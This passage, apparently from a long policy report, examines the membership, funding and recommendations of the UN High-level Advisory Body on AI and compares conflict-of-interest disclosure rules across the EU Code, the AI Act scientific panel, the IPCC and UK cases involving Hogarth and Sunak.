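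Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired the body with Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

The body's regional balance depends on whether members are counted by workplace or nationality. Of the 38 members other than Gill, who worked for the UN, 11 worked in Asia or the Middle East, ten in Europe outside Russia, nine in the United States, four in Africa, three in Latin America or the Caribbean and one in Russia. Half therefore worked in the United States or in Europe outside Russia. The UN's figure of 33 countries apparently goes by nationality, which makes the body look more diverse. Even so, people from Senegal, Kenya, Pakistan and Trinidad helped write this text, which is not true of the EU Code.

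Nobody on the list worked for METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluation nonprofit. Tallinn, who co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, came closest to representing the safety field. Andreas Krause, a professor in Zurich, gave the body a link to commercial testing as a co-founder of LatticeFlow, a firm that assesses AI systems. The body had stronger advocates for rights than the EU's drafting team did. Dad runs a digital-rights organisation, and Birhane, who audits the datasets used to train models, later led *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study of company tactics.

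Company employees sat on the body under their own job titles. This is more open than influence through a nonprofit, since a reader can see that Google's Manyika co-chaired the work and discount it accordingly. But some ties were still missing. Tallinn's UN biography mentions angel investing and a former directorship at DeepMind but not his investment in Anthropic.

### Who staffed it and who paid

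The members served in a personal capacity, with a small secretariat in Gill's office. Gill was both a member and the head of that office, which organised the work and cleared the body's public communications. The first budget in the UN project document was about $358,000, roughly 70% of it for travel. Up to $63,317 was for help with drafting the interim report, including one or more consultants, so the members did not write all of it themselves.

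The staff also listed the project's risks. They gave their highest rating, "very high", to the risk that money from unsuitable donors could damage the UN's reputation.

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI thanks its donors: 11 national governments, the EU, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy of eBay's founder. Neither Open Philanthropy nor any AI company is on the list, which gives no amounts.

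Governments were the donors best placed to influence the text. Germany, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all gave support and had an official or legislator on the body. The Emirates also have a large AI company, G42. This doesn't show that any government's support changed the text, but anyone who worries about Coefficient Giving's grants to EU drafters has the same reason to worry here.

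### From the interim report to the final one

The members published an interim report in December 2023 and the final one on 19 September 2024. The interim report set out five principles, including that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter and international human rights law. It also described seven functions that international institutions might perform, arranged from soft to hard. The softest was building scientific consensus. A later edition of the interim report, the High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes the hardest two as covering risk monitoring with emergency response, and "compliance and accountability based on norms".

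In the consultations that followed, the members received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts. The topics included children, farming, faith, gender, the future of work, and peace and security, which was the subject of three sessions. No session was specifically about loss of control or testing models for dangerous abilities, which had taken up much of the first day at Bletchley.

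Critics of the interim report won at least one clear change. Some said it didn't explain how companies' methods of gathering training data, and their secrecy about it, threaten rights and concentrate economic power. The final report includes a recommendation on this issue.

Monitoring and enforcement received less support from the advisory body. The UN had allowed its members to make detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency, but they decided not to recommend one for now. They wrote that the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers had not been made, and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation.

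They made seven recommendations instead.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Part for companies |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Report every year on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks | None reserved |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments together at the UN twice a year | Invited to speak, as is civil society |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | Represented, as is civil society |
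| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share computing power and data | May contribute and host fellows |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and models in countries that lack them | May donate; private sector has seats on the board |
| Global AI data framework | Agree principles and model contracts for training data | Consulted, with safeguards against commercial capture |
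| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Consulted |

The recommendations give companies several invitations and no duties.

### How the three texts compare

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | International AI Safety Report | *Governing AI for Humanity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | The main subject, through misuse and loss of control | Reviews the evidence and experts' disagreements | A reason to consider an AI agency later |
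| Rights | Important, but mostly for other forums | Bias and privacy in the first edition, not the second | The basis for all governance of AI |
| Development | Supports closing the digital divide | First edition treats unequal access to AI research as a risk | Subject of three of the seven recommendations |
| Company duties | A strong responsibility for safety, mainly through testing; no penalty | None, since it recommends no policies | None in the recommendations |

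The UN text differs most from the others on development. The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven rich countries belonged to all of them and 118 countries belonged to none. It estimated that a useful global fund would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year.

The two texts differ on rights partly because their drafters used different methods. The EU Code's drafters began with what a model can do, while the UN members preferred to ask who is vulnerable, where, and who should answer for the harm. Discrimination is hard to leave out with the UN members' method, because it comes up as soon as one asks how AI affects a job applicant or a defendant. But the method also produces very long lists. The members' own list includes loneliness, fake friends and the underuse of AI, and a regulator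 would struggle to turn it into a set of tests.

The members gave some attention to extreme risks but concentrated on the near term, writing that they did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely. They suggested that governments might need to start creating an agency once there was a prospect of uncontrollable systems or signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late, an argument safety researchers often make. They were more direct about weapons, writing that nobody should automate decisions to kill and urging governments to act on calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

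In May 2024, the members commissioned a poll that shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Gill's office asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were that various harms would become much worse within 18 months.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
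| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Discrimination | 67% |
| Unintended actions by AI systems, such as escaping control | Under 50% |

The order is nearly the reverse of the EU Code's, which makes loss of control compulsory but not discrimination. Answers varied by region and gender. Respondents with technical experience developing AI were less worried than others about most of the harms, but about as worried overall.

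The poll is limited because its respondents came largely from the networks of the body and Gill's office. Its 18-month horizon also gave less weight to loss of control, which many safety researchers expected to become serious later. The same people could have answered quite differently about the next 20 years.

The choice of members does not fully explain why the text was different. Guterres asked for advice on international governance with the UN's development goals in mind, so development would probably have featured prominently whoever sat on the body. At Bletchley, too, the host had settled much of the subject in advance.

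The advisory body included no evaluators, but its text still used the safety field's ideas and vocabulary. The members wanted the proposed AI office to begin its policy work with "risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions", and METR's template uses the same terms. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments four months earlier, so Manyika, Crampton and Murati all knew the idea from their employers. Tallinn would have known it too.

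### Did companies have more influence, or less?

The UN's advisory body had hardly any safety experts, so its text should have been easier on companies if such experts hold companies back, or tougher if they carry company influence. The text was tougher on companies in how it described the problem but easier on them in what it asked for.

The advisory body's members wrote that wealth and decisions were concentrated in a handful of private developers, and that leaving AI governance to those developers or their host countries would be "deeply unfair". They suspected that financial interests were steering research and complained of "open-washing", in which a company makes a model sound more open than it is. They wanted institutions that engaged stakeholders "without being captured by them". The Bletchley Declaration has nothing comparable on market power. A Google executive co-chaired the advisory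 body, but given these criticisms, the companies clearly did not control the text.

The seven recommendations are mild. Under the recommended dialogue, governments could choose to share information about serious AI incidents. The members thought companies' voluntary promises were not enough to deal with disinformation and called for binding commitments, but this appears in a summary of consultations, not in the recommendations. Unlike the EU Code, none of the seven would require a company to test a model before release.

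The companies' seats on the advisory body may be one reason it proposed a small office to coordinate other people's work. In the consultations, private-sector participants often stressed using existing rules to keep AI markets competitive, while some others asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". The small office is closer to what the companies wanted.

Two other explanations fit at least as well. First, the UN's terms of reference required members to "fully respect" national, regional and "industry prerogatives", so a member who wanted strict company duties would have had to argue against the body's mandate. Second, the EU Code was backed by a law, whereas the UN members could only advise governments, many of which did not want an agency. Bletchley is a fairer comparison. Safety experts were closer to the process there, and the result imposed no duties on companies either.

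The documents don't show how much each explanation contributed. The final report represents "a majority consensus", and no member had to agree with every point. Members of the Safety Report's country panel can have an objection printed, but the UN body recorded no dissents, so outsiders can't tell whether Murati argued against an agency, or whether Birhane argued for one and lost. The members did describe one doubt they shared, about whether to recommend what seemed feasible or aim higher, and said they had resolved to do both.

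Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) welcomed the body's work as a potentially useful opportunity for the UN to lead coordination in a fragmented field. Although an outside group, the organisation had closely supported members during the process, so it was not a detached observer. Coordination is also a modest hope, given that the body could have proposed an agency.

On this evidence, having few safety experts did not give companies control, but it may have made the text less precise. People who test models professionally would probably have asked for terms like those evaluators got in the EU Code. The UN members asked for fairness and accountability and left the details to later bodies.

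### What governments built from it

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body's final report came out. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits the body's recommendations with inspiring the Compact. The final report came out too late to do that, but the interim report had been public for nine months, and members had briefed governments several times during the negotiations. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but not to any new binding rules for companies.

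The global fund has gone more slowly. Governments asked Guterres for voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in poorer countries. One option in the resulting paper, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising even the advisory body's lower figure of $350 million a year would require the higher rate on $700 billion of transactions, or the lower rate on $3.5 trillion. The paper also warns against an "undue preponderance of commercial interests" in the fund. That would be hard to avoid if the main donors were technology companies that could stop paying at any time.

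Gill's office became the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which does some of the work intended for the AI office. Gill's office now has an AI governance laboratory in Valencia, according to the UN's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

The scientific panel is the recommendation that governments followed most closely. The advisory body had suggested 30 to 50 members and a first term of three to five years. The General Assembly created a panel of 40 in August 2025, and its members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026, Minkara writes. Guterres had chosen the advisory body himself. For the panel, he proposed the names, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* describes, and governments voted on them. The vote gives the panel a stronger mandate than the Safety Report's writers have, but it also lets governments keep out people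 they dislike.

The United Nations list again mixes regions and types of expertise. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network that works on African languages. Bilal Mateen, listed under Pakistan, trained as a physician and is chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH. Teresa Ludermir is a professor in Brazil, and Yutaka Matsuo is a professor in Tokyo. The panel also openly includes company employees, as the advisory body did.

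The panel's main product is an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Governments left out the quarterly digests on development that the advisory body had wanted. They also planned the Global Dialogue as a yearly rather than twice-yearly meeting, starting in Geneva in July 2026.

The scientific panel has brought the two groups of authors closer together. The advisory body had wanted the panel to build on the Safety Report, and Bengio now helps to lead both. This should reduce duplication, but if the panel and the report rank the same risks as most important, their agreement will be weaker evidence than if they had separate leaders.

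## Would disclosure rules settle the question?

The UN published biographies of the members of its advisory body, but Jaan Tallinn's left out his investment in Anthropic. A declaration of interests might have included it. The bodies behind the AI safety texts had very different rules on such declarations. The EU's own rules were loose for the people who wrote its Code of Practice and much tighter for the scientific panel that now advises on enforcement.

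### What the experts had to declare

The older model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 after outside reviewers urged it to.

| Body | What experts declare | Do past jobs and grants count? | Who checks | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Taskforce | Whatever the technology department's normal policy requires | Not stated | Presumably the department | Not stated | Not stated |
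| EU Code chairs and vice-chairs | Direct and indirect interests related to the Code | Not stated, but applicants also sent a CV | European AI Office | Declarations and CVs "might" appear | None stated |
| AI Act scientific panel | Jobs, unpaid posts, research funding, shares, patents, advocacy, family interests | Yes, for the past five years | European Commission | Declarations and CVs, while the member serves | Rejection, restricted duties or dismissal |
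| International AI Safety Report | Not known | Not known | Not known | Names and current affiliations | Not known |
| UN advisory body | Not known | Not known | Not known | Biographies | Not known |
| UN scientific panel | Potential conflicts of interest | Not known | Not known | Names and affiliations | Not known |
| IPCC | Significant and relevant professional and financial interests | Current jobs and private-sector research funding do | Senior IPCC scientists, for most authors | Usually nothing, as the forms are confidential | No role in the report if the conflict can't be resolved |

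In its call for participants, the European AI Office required applicants for the Code's chair and vice-chair positions to have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, and to declare any direct or indirect interest related to the Code. The office did not say which interests counted, how many years back applicants should look, or what would happen to someone who left something out. It said appointees' declarations "might be made publicly available".

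It is unclear whether the office ever published the declarations. The short biographies that the Commission did publish are a poor substitute because they could leave out past employers, as Nuria Oliver's did. The selection was already controversial. A week before the work began, *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that three lawmakers were asking how the Commission was choosing the chairs. That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, submitted a written question about the appointments (Parltrack, *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS*). Publishing the 13 declarations would have been an easy way to answer some of the doubts.

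Taken literally, the rule for chairs excluded anyone with an interest that could affect their independence. Yet at least three of the nine safety experts worked for organisations that had taken money from Anthropic investors. The declarations would show whether the AI Office knew about those grants and judged them harmless, or never asked.

A year later, the European Commission was much more precise about the scientific panel. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) bars anyone who works for, or has a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The ban applies from the date of application to the end of the two-year term. Other applicants fill in an eight-part form, and the Commission rejects incomplete forms.

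Applicants must list the following:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts from the past five years with any company or nonprofit that has an interest in the panel's field
- seats on such organisations' decision-making or scientific advisory bodies in the same period
- support that they or their research institution received from such organisations, including fellowships and non-monetary help
- current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 in one company, or carrying at least 5% of its votes
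- patents and other rights that the panel's work could affect
- testimony they gave for an organisation, and posts in which they defended an opinion in the field
- relevant interests of their spouse, registered partner, parents and children
- anything else that could appear to undermine their independence.

A declared interest does not automatically count as a conflict. Commission staff review the answers and can appoint the person, refuse, or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from drafting certain opinions. The AI Office also checks applicants against public information such as their publications. Members must update the form when their circumstances change, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who is no longer independent.

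The European Commission publishes each panel member's disclosure form only while the member serves, and it asks search engines not to list the form. A researcher who tries in 2030 to compare a former member's grants with the panel's opinions may find that the form is gone.

### One drafter under seven rules

Suppose a nonprofit that studies AI rules pays the salary of someone who helps draft an international text without separate pay. A foundation provides 60% of the nonprofit's budget, and the foundation's donor owns shares in an AI company. The drafter has never worked for that company and owns no shares in it.

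The drafter would name the nonprofit as an employer on the scientific panel's form, and would also name the foundation, because applicants must declare support for their research institution as well as for themselves. Working unpaid makes no difference. But the question about shares covers only the applicant's own, so the donor's stake would not appear there. The drafter could mention it under "anything else" if they knew about it and thought it mattered.

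| Rule | Would officials learn about the foundation? | Would the public? | Would anyone learn about the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Taskforce | Perhaps | Probably not | Unlikely |
| EU Code chairs | Yes, if the drafter counts it as an indirect interest | Only if the office publishes the form | Only if the drafter volunteers it |
| AI Act scientific panel | Yes | Yes | Only if the drafter volunteers it |
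| International AI Safety Report | Not known | No, only the employer | Not from the contributor list |
| UN advisory body | Not known | Not unless the biography mentions it | Not from the biography |
| UN scientific panel | Perhaps, if the drafter sees a conflict | Not known | Only if the drafter volunteers it |
| IPCC | Perhaps, but a charitable grant may not count as private-sector funding | Probably not | Unlikely |

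Only the scientific panel's rule would reliably make the foundation's name public, and readers would still have to find out what the donor owned. Even then, the form would have to be read broadly enough that the foundation has "an interest in the field", which the Commission does not define, and the nonprofit counts as a research institution.

Also asking applicants to name their employer's largest donors, and any holdings in AI companies that those donors have disclosed, would close most of the gap. Many researchers would have to ask their employer, but a nonprofit knows who pays for most of its work.

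Personal ties are harder to define. The scientific panel's form would cover a drafter's marriage to an AI company executive, but it would not clearly cover a housemate, the kind of tie The Citizens raised about Paul Christiano. A form that covered every friendship in such a small field would be very long and not very useful.

### The Code's paid consultants

Contractors, rather than the Code's unpaid chairs, had some of the closest commercial ties to AI companies. The Commission hired a consortium to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

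Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl looked into all three. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, which gave them a say in its research priorities.

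These ties matter only if the consultants could affect the text. Insiders told the investigators that the consortium mostly handled communications and prepared meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Each of the first two drafts drew more than 300 responses, so a summary could easily determine which objections the chairs noticed. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. The Commission could settle the point by publishing the summaries alongside the original comments.

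Under the EU's financial rules, the Commission should reject a contractor whose conflicting interest could affect its impartiality. The Commission had asked bidders for this contract whether they had a conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management in Finland, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion and that ties to technology firms are not automatically a conflict. He thought the important questions were whether the consultants had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted their declarations or checked for itself. Wavestone would not say what work it had done, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

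In June 2025, the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial stake in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The Ombudsman normally requires people to raise a problem with the institution first. The groups said the Commission had not responded to them, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

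It is unclear what became of the complaint. It does not appear among the integrity and contract cases described in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, which could mean that the Ombudsman rejected it, was still considering it or thought other cases more important.

The groups had a good precedent in a 2020 case, when the previous Ombudsman examined a contract for the asset manager BlackRock to study how bank supervisors should treat environmental and social factors. She concluded that the Commission had not been vigilant enough about conflicts of interest, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. The Ombudsman can't cancel a contract, but a finding against the Commission often changes later practice, since EU institutions responded satisfactorily to 72% of the office's proposals in cases closed in 2024. Such a finding would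 have come too late for the Code.

### Hogarth, Sunak and the EU's AI envoy

Ian Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups before he became chair of the UK Taskforce. Shares in a company the Taskforce might test, or in one of that company's rivals, would be a far more direct interest than a foundation grant to someone's employer. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce said only that all appointments would comply with the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy. The report does not disclose Hogarth's holdings, whether he had sold any, or any decisions he would leave to others.

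The department may have handled this properly. Hogarth could have sold the shares, put them in a trust or stayed out of certain decisions, and any of these might have been enough. But readers of the report had to trust that the department had chosen one of them, while Hogarth was arguing that nobody should have to take AI companies' word for their own safety.

Rishi Sunak's case is different because the tie came later. In 2025, about 14 months after leaving office, he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers had to seek advice on new jobs from a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). In its letter to Sunak, *Business appointment application* (2025), ACOBA described him as the driving force behind the Bletchley summit and recognised that some of his policies could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic.

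The committee nevertheless found no reason to see the job as a reward. Sunak had never met Anthropic one-to-one as prime minister, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. He had met its chief executive in a group in May 2023. That meeting helped revive the idea of a British summit, so it was more important than the letter suggests, but nothing indicates that Sunak expected a job from anyone there.

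ACOBA set these conditions:

- Sunak must not use privileged information from his time in office.
- He must not lobby the British government for Anthropic, use his contacts there to help it, or contact the government on its behalf.
- He must not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the British government's work.
- He must limit his advice to strategy, the world economy and geopolitics, where this does not conflict with his work as prime minister.

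All but the first lasted two years from the day Sunak left office, so they expired in July 2026, less than a year after the letter. A separate ban on paid lobbying still applies to him as a member of Parliament. He said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. ACOBA could not punish a former minister who ignored its advice.

A declaration signed at the time of Bletchley could not have revealed the job Sunak took two years later. Rules on later employment have to cover such jobs, and Taskforce appointees were subject to such rules too. The EU's calls for Code chairs and scientific panel members set no limits on what they may do afterwards, so a drafter of the Code could have joined a signatory company the following month.

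The Commission faced a similar dispute in 2026 over its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, whose unpaid post runs until March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026) reports that Snabe agreed to suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud. Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei and 40 other members of the European Parliament then asked what the safeguards were, because the Commission had not specified them.

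Campaigners also objected to Snabe's investments. In Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies. Leaving a board for ten months does not change what shares a person owns. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) records that the Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into the appointment, after four civil society organisations complained. The envoy has no known part in writing safety texts, but the case shows that knowing a post is unpaid tells readers little about the holder's interests.

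### Does disclosure make advice less biased?

Experiments give some reason for doubt. In a 2005 study, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers with a better view gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when this incentive was disclosed than when it was secret. The people they advised adjusted for the bias, but not by enough, so they ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

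One explanation is that disclosing a conflict of interest makes advisers feel free to push harder. This seems less likely for the EU Code, whose drafters published their reasons and had lawyers and companies checking every line. The other half of the result is more worrying, because an official who learns that a donor to an expert's employer owns shares in Anthropic still doesn't know how much to discount the expert's advice.

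Readers may also ignore disclosures. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John, Loewenstein and colleagues gave some reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the statements made no significant difference to the reviewers' scores.

A disclosure rule can work better if it is announced before anyone has a conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in a 2014 study that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they would have to disclose it. So an early rule might persuade an expert to turn down consulting work for a lab or to sell shares. It would have less effect on the nonprofit employee in the example, who can't refuse the foundation's money without changing jobs.

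These studies test whether disclosure changes advice or how people use it. Publishing declarations also helps journalists and researchers check claims about who paid whom. For example, The Citizens could not establish whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI. A published form would have shown whether he did, and might have cleared him.

### Beliefs and the shortage of candidates

No disclosure form can list everything that might lead experts to favour the companies' approach, such as years of reading the same essays. The scientific panel's question about defending an opinion comes closest, but it would flag campaigners against discrimination as well as campaigners against AI catastrophe, and it would miss anyone who held the same views but had no role promoting them.

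The IPCC's policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias, meaning a strongly held point of view, and deals with bias by choosing teams with a balance of perspectives. If the argument from shared ideas is right, the choice of Code chairs mattered more than their declarations of interest.

The drawbacks of strict exclusion depend on how many candidates there are. The Commission uses outside experts to judge project proposals for its European Defence Fund. Of about 300 people who expressed interest in one round, 52 declared a possible conflict of interest, according to the European Ombudsman. Staff checked their CVs against the companies bidding for money and decided case by case. Rejecting all 52 would have removed about one candidate in six, which would probably still have left the Commission with enough experts.

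AI safety would lose far more. A ban on everyone whose employer had taken money from Coefficient Giving would exclude many of the people who know how to test models for dangerous abilities. A ban on company research grants would also exclude many university computer scientists. Either rule would leave more places for lawyers, aviation engineers and specialists in discrimination. Rights groups might welcome that, but fewer experts would be left to write the clauses on testing.

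The Commission's approach to the scientific panel is a reasonable compromise. The Commission bars company employees and contractors, requires everyone else to declare their ties, and can exclude a member from particular work. A member whose employer depends on an Anthropic investor could sit out an opinion about one of Anthropic's models. Such recusals would have worked badly for the Code. Its safety chapter applies to all the leading companies, so a drafter with a tie to any of them would have had to sit out nearly everything.

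The IPCC has an exception for such cases. It can keep an expert with a conflict of interest if the person's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for accepting it. The AI Office could have done the same for the Code's chairs by publishing a paragraph about each.
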